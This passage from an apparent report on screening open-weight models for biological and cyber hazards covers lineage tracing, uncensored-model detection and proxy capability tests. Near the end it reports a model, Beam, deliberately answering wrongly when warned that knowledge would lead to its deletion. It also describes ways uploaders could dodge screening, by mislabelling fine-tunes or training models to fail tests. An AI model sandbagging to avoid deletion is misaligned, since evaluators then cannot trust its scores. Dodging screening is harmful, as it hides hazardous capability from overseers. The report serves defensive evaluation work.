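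This could make screening unfair as well as ineffective. If two laboratories upload similar models and only one writes a full card, the more careful laboratory is the one that gets inspected. Disclosure of training data was already falling without any such screen, a trend that Longpre and colleagues connect to the growing commercial value of large models. Screening would give developers another reason to withhold this information.

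Hugging Face could require uploaders to name their training data before publishing a model. That would fill in many blanks left by people who did not bother, but the company could not easily check the answers. An uploader who wanted to avoid attention could enter a generic name or the name of a harmless dataset.

Laufer and colleagues have published their 2025 collection, so a screener can compare it with the current hub to find models that have since lost a tag. The disappearance of a model's virology tags soon after screening began would be a good reason to examine it. The comparison would work only for models uploaded before their makers knew what was being screened for.

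## Using lineage to group copies and infer risk

A subject search treats every repository separately, although hundreds of thousands of them hold models made from other models. If a screener knows which model came from which, one test result may apply to many repositories. A blank model card also matters less, because the parent's card may have useful information. Both uses depend on how reliably uploaders record parentage and how closely a derivative resembles its parent.

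### Family trees

Hugging Face records a model's lineage in tags, as it does licences and languages. For example, a fine-tune's record can contain a tag that begins with "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's name. A program can read these tags and link each parent to its children. The links form a family tree if every model has at most one parent, but a merge has two or more, so a family that includes merges is a network.

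In the Granite 3.1 family that Laufer and colleagues mapped, the base model's test result might also apply to its 13 quantizations. Testing the base and its 5 fine-tunes would then cover 19 models with 6 tests. The other 128 models descend from two of those fine-tunes. If they have the same mix of fine-tunes and quantizations as the first generation, about 36 would need their own tests, for a total of 42 tests across 147 models. If all 128 were fine-tunes, the total would be 134, and grouping would save only 13 tests.

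Many models can't be placed in a tree. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a listed parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the tags alone don't show how many are derivatives with a missing tag.

### When a copy can share its parent's result

An exact copy of a model can always share the original's screening result. A program can recognise a copy without running either model by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents.

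If a model is found harmless, the same finding can nearly always be applied to its quantizations, because rounding the weights adds no knowledge. A finding that the model is hazardous is less certain to apply, because heavy compression can make a model noticeably less capable. The screener also needs to know that the repository actually contains a quantization. Someone could avoid testing by uploading a virology fine-tune and tagging it as a compressed copy of a well-tested chat model. Spot checks of the weights would discourage this.

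The screener has to test an adapter together with its base model, and should treat the pair like a fine-tune.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, provide some evidence on what models inherit from their parent models, though only for refusals, not capability. They put 55 harmful requests to uncensored models, 12 made by each of four methods, and to the models they came from.

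| How the uncensored model was made | Requests it answered | Requests its parents answered |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Direct removal of refusals | 68.0% | 12.5% |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% |

The compressed copies behaved much like their parents, but the models with further training did not. Merged models fell between their parents. For example, merging a model that answered 85% of the requests with one that answered 47% produced a model that answered 58%. The figures for further training are not typical of fine-tunes in general, because Lin and colleagues sampled only derivatives they had already identified as uncensored. A model fine-tuned to teach Welsh, for example, would probably refuse about as often as its parent.

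### UFinder

Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to find uncensored models whose descriptions do not identify them as such. Their program, UFinder, identifies them by the models and datasets they were built from. If someone takes a model that rarely refuses and trains it on a dataset of harmful answers, the result probably won't refuse either, even if nothing on its card indicates this.

UFinder works on a graph of 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets. Arrows run from each model or dataset to whatever people made from it, including fine-tunes, merges, compressed copies, plain duplicates and new datasets. For each item, Lin and colleagues collect its description, the parents and datasets it names, and its architecture. An embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers, turns these into a list of 4,096 numbers. One more entry records whether the item is a model or a dataset.

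A neural network then updates each item's numbers using those of its neighbours:

new numbers for *v* = sum over neighbours *u* of *α*(*v*,*u*) × *W* × old numbers for *u*

*W* is a table of learned values that the network applies to every item. The attention weight *α*(*v*,*u*) sets how much neighbour *u* counts for item *v*, and the weights for each item add up to 1. The network learns these weights too, so a toxic training dataset can count for more than a distantly related model. A final step turns the new numbers into a probability for each label, and UFinder assigns each item the most probable label.

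The network learned from 1,218 uncensored models, the same number of censored ones, and 171 labelled datasets. Of the uncensored models, 352 came from an online directory and 866 were randomly selected from models their uploaders had tagged as uncensored. For the censored examples, two reviewers spent five days reading descriptions of models from established organisations and kept the models described as safety-trained. The network learned which combinations of text and relatives go with each label, then labelled the rest of the graph.

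It identified 11,598 models as uncensored, 68% of the graph. Of these, 8,647 are compressed copies, so grouping them with their parents would leave 2,951 models to test. 10a Labs' later count shows a similar excess of copies over originals.

UFinder correctly classified 98.9% of the labelled models held out from its training. On the same models, a keyword search was right 74% of the time, and a large language model that read each description separately was right 85% of the time. Label propagation, a simpler method that in its standard form passes labels along the arrows and ignores descriptions, reached 87%. Text and lineage together therefore seem to work better than either alone. But Lin and colleagues did not report a version of their network trained only on descriptions, so it is hard to tell how much lineage contributes. The test was also easier than the real task, because UFinder reads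 descriptions and the labelled models were ones whose descriptions revealed their status.

### What the check of 84 models shows

Lin and colleagues also ran 84 of the uncensored models and confirmed all of them. This is good evidence of high precision. If the 84 were a simple random sample, this result would rule out an error rate above about 3.5%, with 95% confidence.

The sample was less random than that, because Lin and colleagues drew 12 models for each of the four methods in the table, 48 in all, and then added their parents. The other 36 uncensored models were apparently among those parents. With 48 random draws, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 6%. Compressed copies are three-quarters of the full list but only 12 of the 48, and 12 successes out of 12 rule out only error rates above 22%. The true rate is probably much lower, because a compressed copy of an uncensored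 model is very likely to be uncensored too.

On average, the 84 confirmed models answered 69% of the harmful requests, while 22 censored models answered 23%. Two language models rated how harmful the answers were, but no specialist checked whether any of the answers would have worked.

The check does not measure recall, because Lin and colleagues sampled only from models that UFinder had flagged. Some of the models it missed could be among the 5,506 in the graph that it did not flag. Lin and colleagues tested 22 censored models, but these were parents of flagged models, not a random sample of the unflagged ones. Many more could be outside the graph, which covered a small part of a hub that already had about 700,000 language models in 2024. Lin and colleagues found 15,732 of their 17,104 models by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", so a model that matched none of them had little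 chance of being included.

The precision would not hold for the whole hub either. Suppose UFinder wrongly flags 1% of ordinary models, about its error rate on the labelled ones. Few of the models it flags in its own graph would be false alarms, because most models there are uncensored. But on a hub where 0.5% of models are uncensored, about two out of three flagged models would be false alarms.

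### Could the method find hazardous capability?

UFinder's network could learn to predict a different label, such as hazardous capability, but examples would be much harder to get. People advertise uncensored models, so two reviewers and a directory were enough to label more than 2,000. Nobody tags a model as able to help with growing a pathogen, so specialists would have to test each example. At one week per model, 2,436 examples would take one team about 47 years. If models were tested at random and one in 1,000 were hazardous, finding 1,218 hazardous ones would take about 1.2 million tests. Scores from automated tests would be a more realistic source of labels, but the network would then learn to predict the score and would repeat any mistakes the test makes.

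The choice of training examples would matter as much as their number. A network trained only on hazardous virology models and harmless chatbots would learn to flag anything about viruses. It would also need harmless models that resemble hazardous ones, such as virology fine-tunes that specialists had tested and found harmless. The examples would have to come from several model families and sizes, so that the network didn't just learn to recognise one popular base model. Labelled datasets would help too, especially if specialists could distinguish those that teach a practical skill from those that only discuss a subject.

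Even with good examples, it would probably be harder to predict a model's capability from its relatives than to predict whether it refuses requests. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that training on harmful answers removes refusals fairly reliably. Whether training on virology papers makes a model useful to a virologist depends on the size of the base model, the quality of the data and the skill of the person doing the training. A graph of names and descriptions contains only some of this information.

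UFinder tended to miss uncensored items that had more links to censored relatives than to uncensored ones. For the same reason, it would likely miss the first hazardous fine-tune in a large family of harmless models. The method would be more useful after experts had confirmed one hazardous model, when it could help find others made from that model or from the same data.

### Recovering lineage from weights

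Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a screener can look for a missing parent by comparing weights. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, measure the distance between two models *u* and *v* with *L* layers as

distance(*u*, *v*) = (1/*L*) × sum over layers *l* of ‖*u*ₗ − *v*ₗ‖

Here ‖*u*ₗ − *v*ₗ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights in layer *l*. In a test family of 21 models, this distance rose almost linearly with the number of steps between two models in the tree, with a correlation of 0.99. For models made with the most common type of adapter, the method uses the rank of the difference between the weights, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. These adapters are designed to keep the rank low.

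The distance from *u* to *v* is the same as from *v* to *u*, so it cannot show which is the parent. To identify the parent, the method uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. The researchers found that extreme weights become more common while a model learns general skills and less common while it specialises, so in a family of fine-tunes the parent should have the higher kurtosis. The method then looks for the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each arrow that conflicts with the expected change in kurtosis. The user has to specify which kind of training each model had.

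Comparing weights to infer lineage does not require running the models, but it does require downloading them. For 1,000 models with seven billion parameters each, a screener would download about 14 terabytes and compare about 500,000 pairs. The number of pairs rises with the square of the number of models, so it would help to sort them by architecture first, since only models with the same architecture can be related in this way.

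### Recovering lineage from outputs

A second approach compares what models write. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random snippets of text and record how often they choose the same next token (a word or part of a word):

*μ* = number of snippets with the same next token ÷ number of snippets

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test needs a baseline. The researchers measure how often the suspected child agrees with several control models that are not its parents. They conclude that the suspected parent is the real one only if its *μ* is significantly higher than that of every control. For a control with agreement *μ*ᵢ, the standard statistic for comparing two proportions over *T* snippets is

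*z* = (*μ* − *μ*ᵢ) ÷ √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*)

where *p* is the average of *μ* and *μ*ᵢ. Suppose a fine-tune agrees with its suspected parent on 55% of 1,000 snippets and with the closest control on 40%. Then *z* is about 6.7, which would almost never happen by chance. If the figures were 42% and 40%, *z* would be about 0.9. A gap of that size would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so the test would not name a parent. The threshold for significance also gets stricter as the number of controls grows.

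The researchers tried this on two collections with more than 600 models in total. With 3,000 snippets, 90–95% of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs. With more snippets, the test finds more of the true pairs but also picks up slight resemblances between unrelated models that learned from similar data. The choice of controls matters a lot. With only four chosen at random, 55% of the named parents were correct in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models.

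Each snippet requires only one token of output, and choosing the snippets carefully cut the number needed from 3,000 to about 500. Downloading and loading the models takes most of the time. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one takes at least ten minutes. If two million models on the hub name no parent, installing them all would take one machine about 38 years, or 100 machines between four and five months. A well-funded institute could do that, though the larger models would need more powerful machines. Nikolić and colleagues tested only language models with up to four billion parameters.

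They also assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the test. Someone could hide a model's origin by altering its outputs, and heavy retraining can hide it unintentionally. A screener could use the test to fill in tags that people forgot, but a negative result doesn't prove that a model has no parent.

### How well relatives predict a score

Once a tree exists, a screener can estimate an untested model's score from those of its tested relatives. Horwitz and colleagues tried this when they proposed a "model atlas", a single graph of all public models. They used a family of 17,500 models descended from Mistral 7B, of which only 300 had scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They predicted each model's score by averaging the scores of the five tested models the fewest steps away in the tree. The predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with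 8.5 points for a baseline that ignored the tree.

An average error of 3.1 points is surprisingly good for a method that never runs the model in question, but the largest errors matter more for screening than the typical one. The mean squared error was 23.5, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 4.8 points. That is high relative to the average error and suggests that a few predictions were much further off. An average of relatives' scores will also tend to underestimate a model that is much better than its relatives, such as the obscure Mistral 7B fine-tune that beat the popular version by 40 points in Kahana and colleagues' mathematics test.

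TruthfulQA does not test hazardous knowledge. The scores of related models could help a screener decide which models to test first, but they are weak grounds for not testing a specialist fine-tune.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer can also train the base model to be as dangerous as possible and measure the result. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They made a version of the larger model that no longer refused requests, and trained further versions to perform as well as possible in biology and computer security.

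The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the biology version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had trained it specifically for that. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a stronger closed model, on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the others.

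The computer-security version hardly improved. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. It failed all five simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not improve its results by removing refusals. Web browsing, which the researchers had expected to help, was useful in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through long tasks.

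According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached "High", its threshold for serious concern. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI was assessing a model that it wanted to release, but it also asked outside experts to review the method. The experts made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11.

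The zero score shows that a screener shouldn't apply a parent model's score to its descendants without knowing why the parent got it. A base model that refuses every question will look harmless, but its uncensored child may be hazardous. The screener should apply the score of a version that answers the questions.

The experiment also suggests a way to cover a whole family with one set of tests. If a team with expert knowledge and a large budget can't push a base model past a threshold, most hobbyists who fine-tune it probably can't either. Such testing could be worth several million dollars for a base model with 100,000 derivatives, but it would be far too expensive to repeat for every small base model on the hub.

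Such a result gives a margin of safety but no guarantee. Wallace and colleagues say that they may have underestimated what was possible, because their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. They had also removed about half of the material in several biology datasets before the original training, and restoring it might have helped an attacker, though the removal seems to have had little effect. The model's biology scores were in line with those of o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that filtering. A base model trained less thoroughly than gpt-oss may have more room to improve.

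The approach also narrows the list only when the worst-case version stays below the threshold. If it doesn't, any fine-tune in the family may have crossed the threshold too, and the screener still has to find out which ones did.

### Models that lineage misses

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. The student can acquire some of the teacher's skills without receiving its weights, so comparing weights would not link the two. A student's tags may name the small model it started from and omit the large one it learned from. The student could then have an ability that none of its recorded ancestors had. Comparing outputs might detect the resemblance, but Horwitz and colleagues list distillation as an unsolved problem for methods that map models.

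Merges are hard to trace because they have several parents. Horwitz and colleagues' 2024 method allows only one parent per model, and the provenance test is designed to find the single best match. Even with complete records, the parents' test results might not show whether a merge is hazardous. Someone could merge a fine-tune that has extensive virology knowledge but weak reasoning with one that has strong reasoning but no virology knowledge. Both parents might score too low on an expert test to raise concern, while the merge scores high enough to do so. Lin and colleagues found 744 uncensored merges, including one that combined six models in three stages.

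Small specialised models trained from scratch, including many biological models, have no parent, so no earlier test result would apply to them. A screener who had mapped the whole hub could identify these models by their lack of relatives and test them separately. Tags alone aren't enough to do this, because a protein model with no parent looks the same as a fine-tune whose uploader left the parent field blank.

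## Cheap automated tests of hazardous capability

Download counts, model cards and family trees give only indirect evidence about what a model can do, so a screener has to run the model to get direct evidence. A proxy evaluation gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a program scores the results. Experts write the questions once, and a screener can then test a thousand more models without them. Studies of how much a model helps real people in a laboratory are slow, expensive and ethically constrained, so *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) argues that they cannot replace tests that can run on many models.

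### Multiple-choice tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on computer security. The questions cover knowledge someone might need before attempting an attack. Its developers left out information they considered too sensitive to publish.

A program can score WMDP without the model writing anything. The company Reflection AI used this method on the chemistry questions when it released Beam, its first open-weight model, as Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. The program shows the model a question, four options and the word "Answer:", then looks up the probability that the model assigns to each letter:

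chosen answer = the letter *ℓ* in {A, B, C, D} with the highest *p*(*ℓ* | question)

Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. The method needs only one short calculation per question, and the model cannot write a refusal. It also cannot work through the problem first, so the score may understate what a model trained to reason at length can do.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is harder. It has 279 questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments, of which 107 need no images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no incorrect ones:

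accuracy = questions with exactly the right set of statements ÷ all questions

Four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg's 2025 analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. The scoring helps explain this low average. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time would get the whole question right only about 26% of the time.

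Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about biological risk than WMDP. VCT targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, while many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz.

### Where open models stand

Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models. Besides WMDP and VCT, it used three more tests from SecureBio. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. In World-Class Biology, models write answers to research problems, and three language models grade the answers against an expert's marking guide.

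| Test | Questions | Human experts | Best of the 13 models | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% |
| VCT, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 61.0% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | none reported | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) | 62.4% |

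The comparison with experts is approximate, because on some tests each expert answered only questions that matched their expertise. But the gap is large, and all 13 models beat the experts on both the molecular biology and the human pathogen tests.

An older group of open models scored lower. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a programming model with 32 billion parameters to three larger models. On a text-only version of VCT with 101 questions, the Code World Model scored 23.8%, about the same as human experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest of the four, at 40.7%.

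A screener who sent every model scoring above the expert level to specialists would therefore select all the leading open models, which can be identified without a test. The tests would be more useful for the hundreds of thousands of smaller derivatives, but neither company tested those, so the published scores don't show how many would score above the expert level.

### How precise a score is

A test samples a model's knowledge, so its score has a margin of error. If a model would answer a share *p* of all such questions correctly, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of

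√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so about 95% of scores would fall within 10 points of the true value. Five models scored between 60% and 61% on the 100-question human pathogen test, which is too close to rank them.

Meta's published intervals for the Code World Model are narrower on longer tests. They are ±2.3 points on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and ±4.5 on the 408 chemistry questions, close to what the formula predicts. On VCT the interval is ±6.2, while the formula gives ±8.3, probably because Meta ran the questions several times and averaged the results. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions.

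Suppose specialists want to examine every model that would answer at least 35% of such questions correctly. If the screener discards models that score below 30% on a 100-question test, a model whose true rate is exactly 35% has about a one in eight chance of being discarded. Lowering the cut-off to 24% reduces that chance to about 1% but lets more weak models through.

Comparing a fine-tune with its parent on the same questions gives a more precise result than comparing two separate scores. Suppose the fine-tune answers 12 questions that its parent missed, and misses 4 that its parent answered. It is 8 points ahead on 100 questions, and the standard error of that difference is

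√((12 + 4)/100 − 0.08²) ÷ √100 ≈ 3.9 points

Without the pairing, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the gain would look like chance. A paired comparison suits a hub because it can detect a fine-tune that has gained an unusual amount of virology knowledge, even if its overall score is modest.

### Shortening a test

Reflection AI allowed up to 65,536 tokens per answer and ran each test three times. Three runs of a 100-question test could therefore use almost 20 million tokens per model. That is practical for 13 models but not for a whole hub, so a screener would want a shorter test.

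Dropping questions at random is inefficient, because a quarter of the questions gives twice the standard error. An item-response model, a standard tool in educational testing, helps choose which questions to keep. It gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

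P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The information a question provides about ability is

*a*² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information when the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With *a* = 1.5, a question of exactly the right difficulty provides 0.56 units of information, and one that is two units too easy provides 0.10. Twenty questions of the right difficulty therefore provide about as much information as 110 of the easy ones. The best questions for a screen are those that a model at the cut-off would get right half the time, because a screener doesn't need to know exactly how good the strongest models are or how bad the weakest are.

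The screener can also stop early by discarding any model that gets all of the first ten questions wrong. On VCT-style questions, this would remove about 74% of weak models that answer 3% correctly, but only about 1.3% of models that answer 35% correctly. The rule works much less well on WMDP, where even a model that guesses will usually get at least one of ten questions right.

Shortening a test with an item-response model requires estimates of each question's difficulty and discrimination, based on the answers of many models. Shortened tests are usually checked by predicting the full-test scores of models that weren't used to choose the questions. The average error of those predictions can be small even if the errors for unusual models are large. The simple item-response model assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's answers. A model fine-tuned on virology may break that assumption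 by answering hard virology questions and failing easy ones on bacteria. If the shortened test leaves out virology, the screen will miss that model.

### Tests of practical skill

In computer security, a program can check whether an attack worked. "Capture the flag" challenges place a hidden piece of text in a simulated system, and a model passes if it retrieves the text. Meta used 40 such challenges from a public collection called Cybench. It gave each model ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The full set takes up to 100 hours of computer time per model, though attempts can run in parallel.

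The same four models also answered the computer-security questions in WMDP, with nearly the opposite ranking.

| Model | WMDP, computer security | Cybench challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 |

Four models are too few to show that knowledge and skill are unrelated, and the difference between 7 and 11 solved challenges could be chance. But a screener who kept only the two models with the highest WMDP scores would have discarded the one that solved the most challenges. Screening for cyber capability probably requires at least a few practical tasks. Reflection AI used 50 unpublished tasks from the security company Irregular, so Beam could not have memorised the solutions.

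Some biological tasks also allow automatic checks. In one from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, a model with access to software tools divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could later join, and a program checks the design. The version Reflection AI used has only ten sequences, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten at least once in three attempts. Because nearly every strong model passes, the test can help eliminate weak models but can't distinguish among strong ones. Passing also doesn't show that the pieces would join in a laboratory.

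### Measuring refusals

A model that scores badly on a written test may lack the knowledge or may have declined to answer. BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts by 15 specialists at SecureBio, helps distinguish the two. Of the prompts, 398 ask for high-risk information that a model should refuse to give the general public, and 144 are harmless questions that it should answer.

BioTIER can't measure hazardous capability because its grading doesn't check whether responses are correct. Three language models grade each response by majority vote on whether it contains what the prompt asked for, so a confident wrong answer counts the same as a useful one.

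Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, and the open-weight ones refused between 5.6% and 47.1% of the high-risk prompts. Reflection AI later recorded higher rates for two newer open models, 64.6% for Beam and 77.1% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. Anyone can find uncensored versions of open models on the hub, so a high refusal rate is a poor reason to discard a model. A high rate also makes a low score on a knowledge test less reliable, because the model may have refused questions it could answer.

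The two sets of results also show how much scoring details matter. Marshall and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the high-risk prompts, while Reflection AI found that it refused 61.3% of the same number of prompts. The gap is too large to be sampling error. The two teams used different models as judges, and Reflection AI counted an empty answer as a refusal, while Marshall and colleagues first checked whether the model's recorded reasoning contained the information. Neither team explains the gap, but either difference could have contributed to it.

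A screener only needs to test each version of a downloadable model once, because its weights are fixed, whereas the safeguards around a hosted model can change. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after a few weeks, its refusal rate had risen by 28 points, apparently because Google had changed those safeguards.

### Tests for biological sequence models

Written questions don't work for models that read DNA or protein sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for such models. It makes three measurements, all on viruses.

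Sequence modelling measures how well a model predicts the next letter in the genome of a virus that infects humans. The score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) × sum over letters *j* of log *p*(letter *j* | earlier letters))

*L* is the length of the sequence. A model that treats the four DNA letters as equally likely has a perplexity of 4, and one that always predicts the right letter with certainty has a perplexity of 1. The collection contains 10.2 million sequences, but a screener could use a small sample.

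Mutational effect prediction tests whether a model can predict which mutations help or harm a virus. Laboratories have already measured these effects for 156,178 variants in 16 datasets. The model assigns each variant a probability, and the test compares the ranking by probability with the ranking by laboratory measurement. The score is a rank correlation, which is 0 if the rankings are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly.

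The virulence prediction test measures whether a model's internal activations contain information about how deadly an influenza strain is to mice. It has only 369 examples.

These tests need fairly little computing power because the model only reads sequences. Wei and colleagues give computing times only for further training, so the testing times here are estimates. If the variants average 1,500 letters, a seven-billion-parameter model would take about three hours to read all of them on one high-end AI processor running at 300 trillion operations per second. A sample of 5,000 variants would take about six minutes.

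Wei and colleagues mainly tested Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data, and found that further training could recover some of the filtered knowledge. A screener therefore can't assume that a derivative lacks an ability just because the base model's developer removed the relevant data.

The three measurements aren't interchangeable. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on influenza sequences, its perplexity fell sharply but its virulence predictions hardly improved. A screener who used only perplexity, the simplest measurement, could overestimate such a model's hazardous capability. The scores are also hard to translate into risk. Wei, Siegel and Henderson summarize the work in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. They put the correlation for mutational effects at about 0.2, which they consider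 far too low for reliable misuse, but nobody has established how high it would need to be.

BioRiskEval also covers only part of the field. Its virulence data come from one type of virus, and it doesn't test whether a model can design a working protein. Protein models need a different scoring formula from DNA models, so a screener would have to sort biological models by input type before testing them. Reviewers can also rate a biological tool from its published paper, without running the tool.

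### Reading capability from activations

Some knowledge may be present inside a model without appearing in its answers. A linear probe looks for it in the activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads an input. Researchers run the model on examples with known answers, record the activations *h* from one layer, and find the weights *w* that best predict the answers:

predicted value = *w* · *h*

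Researchers then test the probe's predictions on examples not used to train it. If a simple weighted sum predicts the answers well, the layer must contain relevant information.

Wei and colleagues tried this on the original Evo 2. The model's own probabilities barely correlated with the laboratory ranking of mutations (0.034 across the 16 datasets). A probe reached 0.159 on most of the same data. For virulence, a probe on the best layer reached 0.46 after training on only 37 examples. A screener who looked only at the model's outputs would have underestimated the model's capability.

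But a probe also learns from its own training examples, so it can find patterns that don't depend on the model's biological knowledge. As a control, Wei and colleagues ran the virulence probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model not trained on DNA sequences. The best correlation was about 0.26, more than half of Evo 2's. Both figures are also inflated because the researchers picked the best of about 30 layers instead of fixing the layer in advance.

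Probing still requires running the model, but the model processes each example only once instead of writing a long answer. This saves computation for chat models that reason at length. However, the screener needs labelled examples and has to fit a new probe for each model, since the same layer can hold different information in different models.

Predicting hazardous capability from the weights alone would save more, because the screener would not have to run the model. But the evidence so far comes from activations, which require running it. Methods for tracing lineage compare weights to find related models, but they don't show what a model has learned. The size of a weight change isn't a safe guide either, because removing a model's refusals may change the weights only slightly and still raise its score sharply.

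### Scores that are too high

A high score on a virology test may only reflect general ability. Large models that interpret questions accurately, recall many facts and eliminate unlikely options tend to do well on most difficult exams. A screener can allow for this by comparing a model's virology score with its scores on harmless subjects such as geology. A model that does much better on virology is more likely to have had specialised training.

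Leaked questions can also inflate scores. WMDP is public, so its questions can end up in training data by accident, or an uploader can train on them to get an impressive score. Private tests reduce the problem. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that only AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request access to its prompts. A screener can also keep the questions private by testing downloaded models on a private computer. A model that does far better on WMDP than on a private test of the same subject has probably seen the public questions.

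False positives waste specialists' time but do not cause a hazardous model to be missed. They matter more when a screener tests millions of models, because even a low false-positive rate then produces a long list of harmless models to review.

### Scores that are too low

A capable model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its knowledge, the simplest being the format of its answers. Reflection AI told models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where $LETTERS stood for their choices. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program treated their answers as missing until the company corrected for it. Meta had similar trouble with two of its four models and used another language model to extract the answers. Both companies noticed the problem because they were studying a few models closely, but someone running the same program on 50,000 fine-tunes might miss it.

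The prompt can also affect test results. Meta found that its Code World Model did better on written biology and chemistry questions without the standard opening instruction Meta used elsewhere. Many derivatives on a hub come without documentation of the settings they need, so a screener would have to guess them or copy the parent model's.

Refusals lower scores too. Reflection AI counted them as wrong answers on VCT and the other multiple-choice tests from SecureBio. The effect was small on World-Class Biology, where Beam refused 4.9% of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.8% when Reflection AI excluded them. The effect can be much larger, as with gpt-oss's score of zero on OpenAI's questions about biological threats. Refusals may be harder to spot in practical tests. On some of Meta's hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b gave general advice about solving the problem without attempting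 it.

Giving a model too little time to reason has a similar effect. Models that reason in writing may use thousands of tokens before they answer, and they score zero on a question if a token limit cuts off their answer. A screener who lowers the limit to save money will reduce the scores of these models, often the strongest ones, more than those of others.

Finally, a model may give wrong answers on purpose. Reflection AI tested whether models do this when a prompt warns that advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. The model Beam did so at a measurable rate, while GLM-5.3-Flash did not. Ordinary virology tests contain no such warning, so deliberate wrong answers are unlikely to affect most results. But an uploader who expected screening could train a model to fail well-known tests.

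### What the scores predict

Even an accurate score only loosely predicts how much a model would help someone in practice. Ho and Berg argue that the tests leave out much of what makes biological weapons difficult to make, such as manual skill and access to a laboratory. They think a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they consider a high score ambiguous. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the evidence could not rule out serious help.

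Studies with human participants support this caution. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports sharply different results for computer work and laboratory work. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete virology-related laboratory tasks, though they made slightly more progress on intermediate steps. In a separate study of biology tasks done on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A written test is probably a better guide to how much a model helps with planning and analysis than to how much it helps at the laboratory bench.

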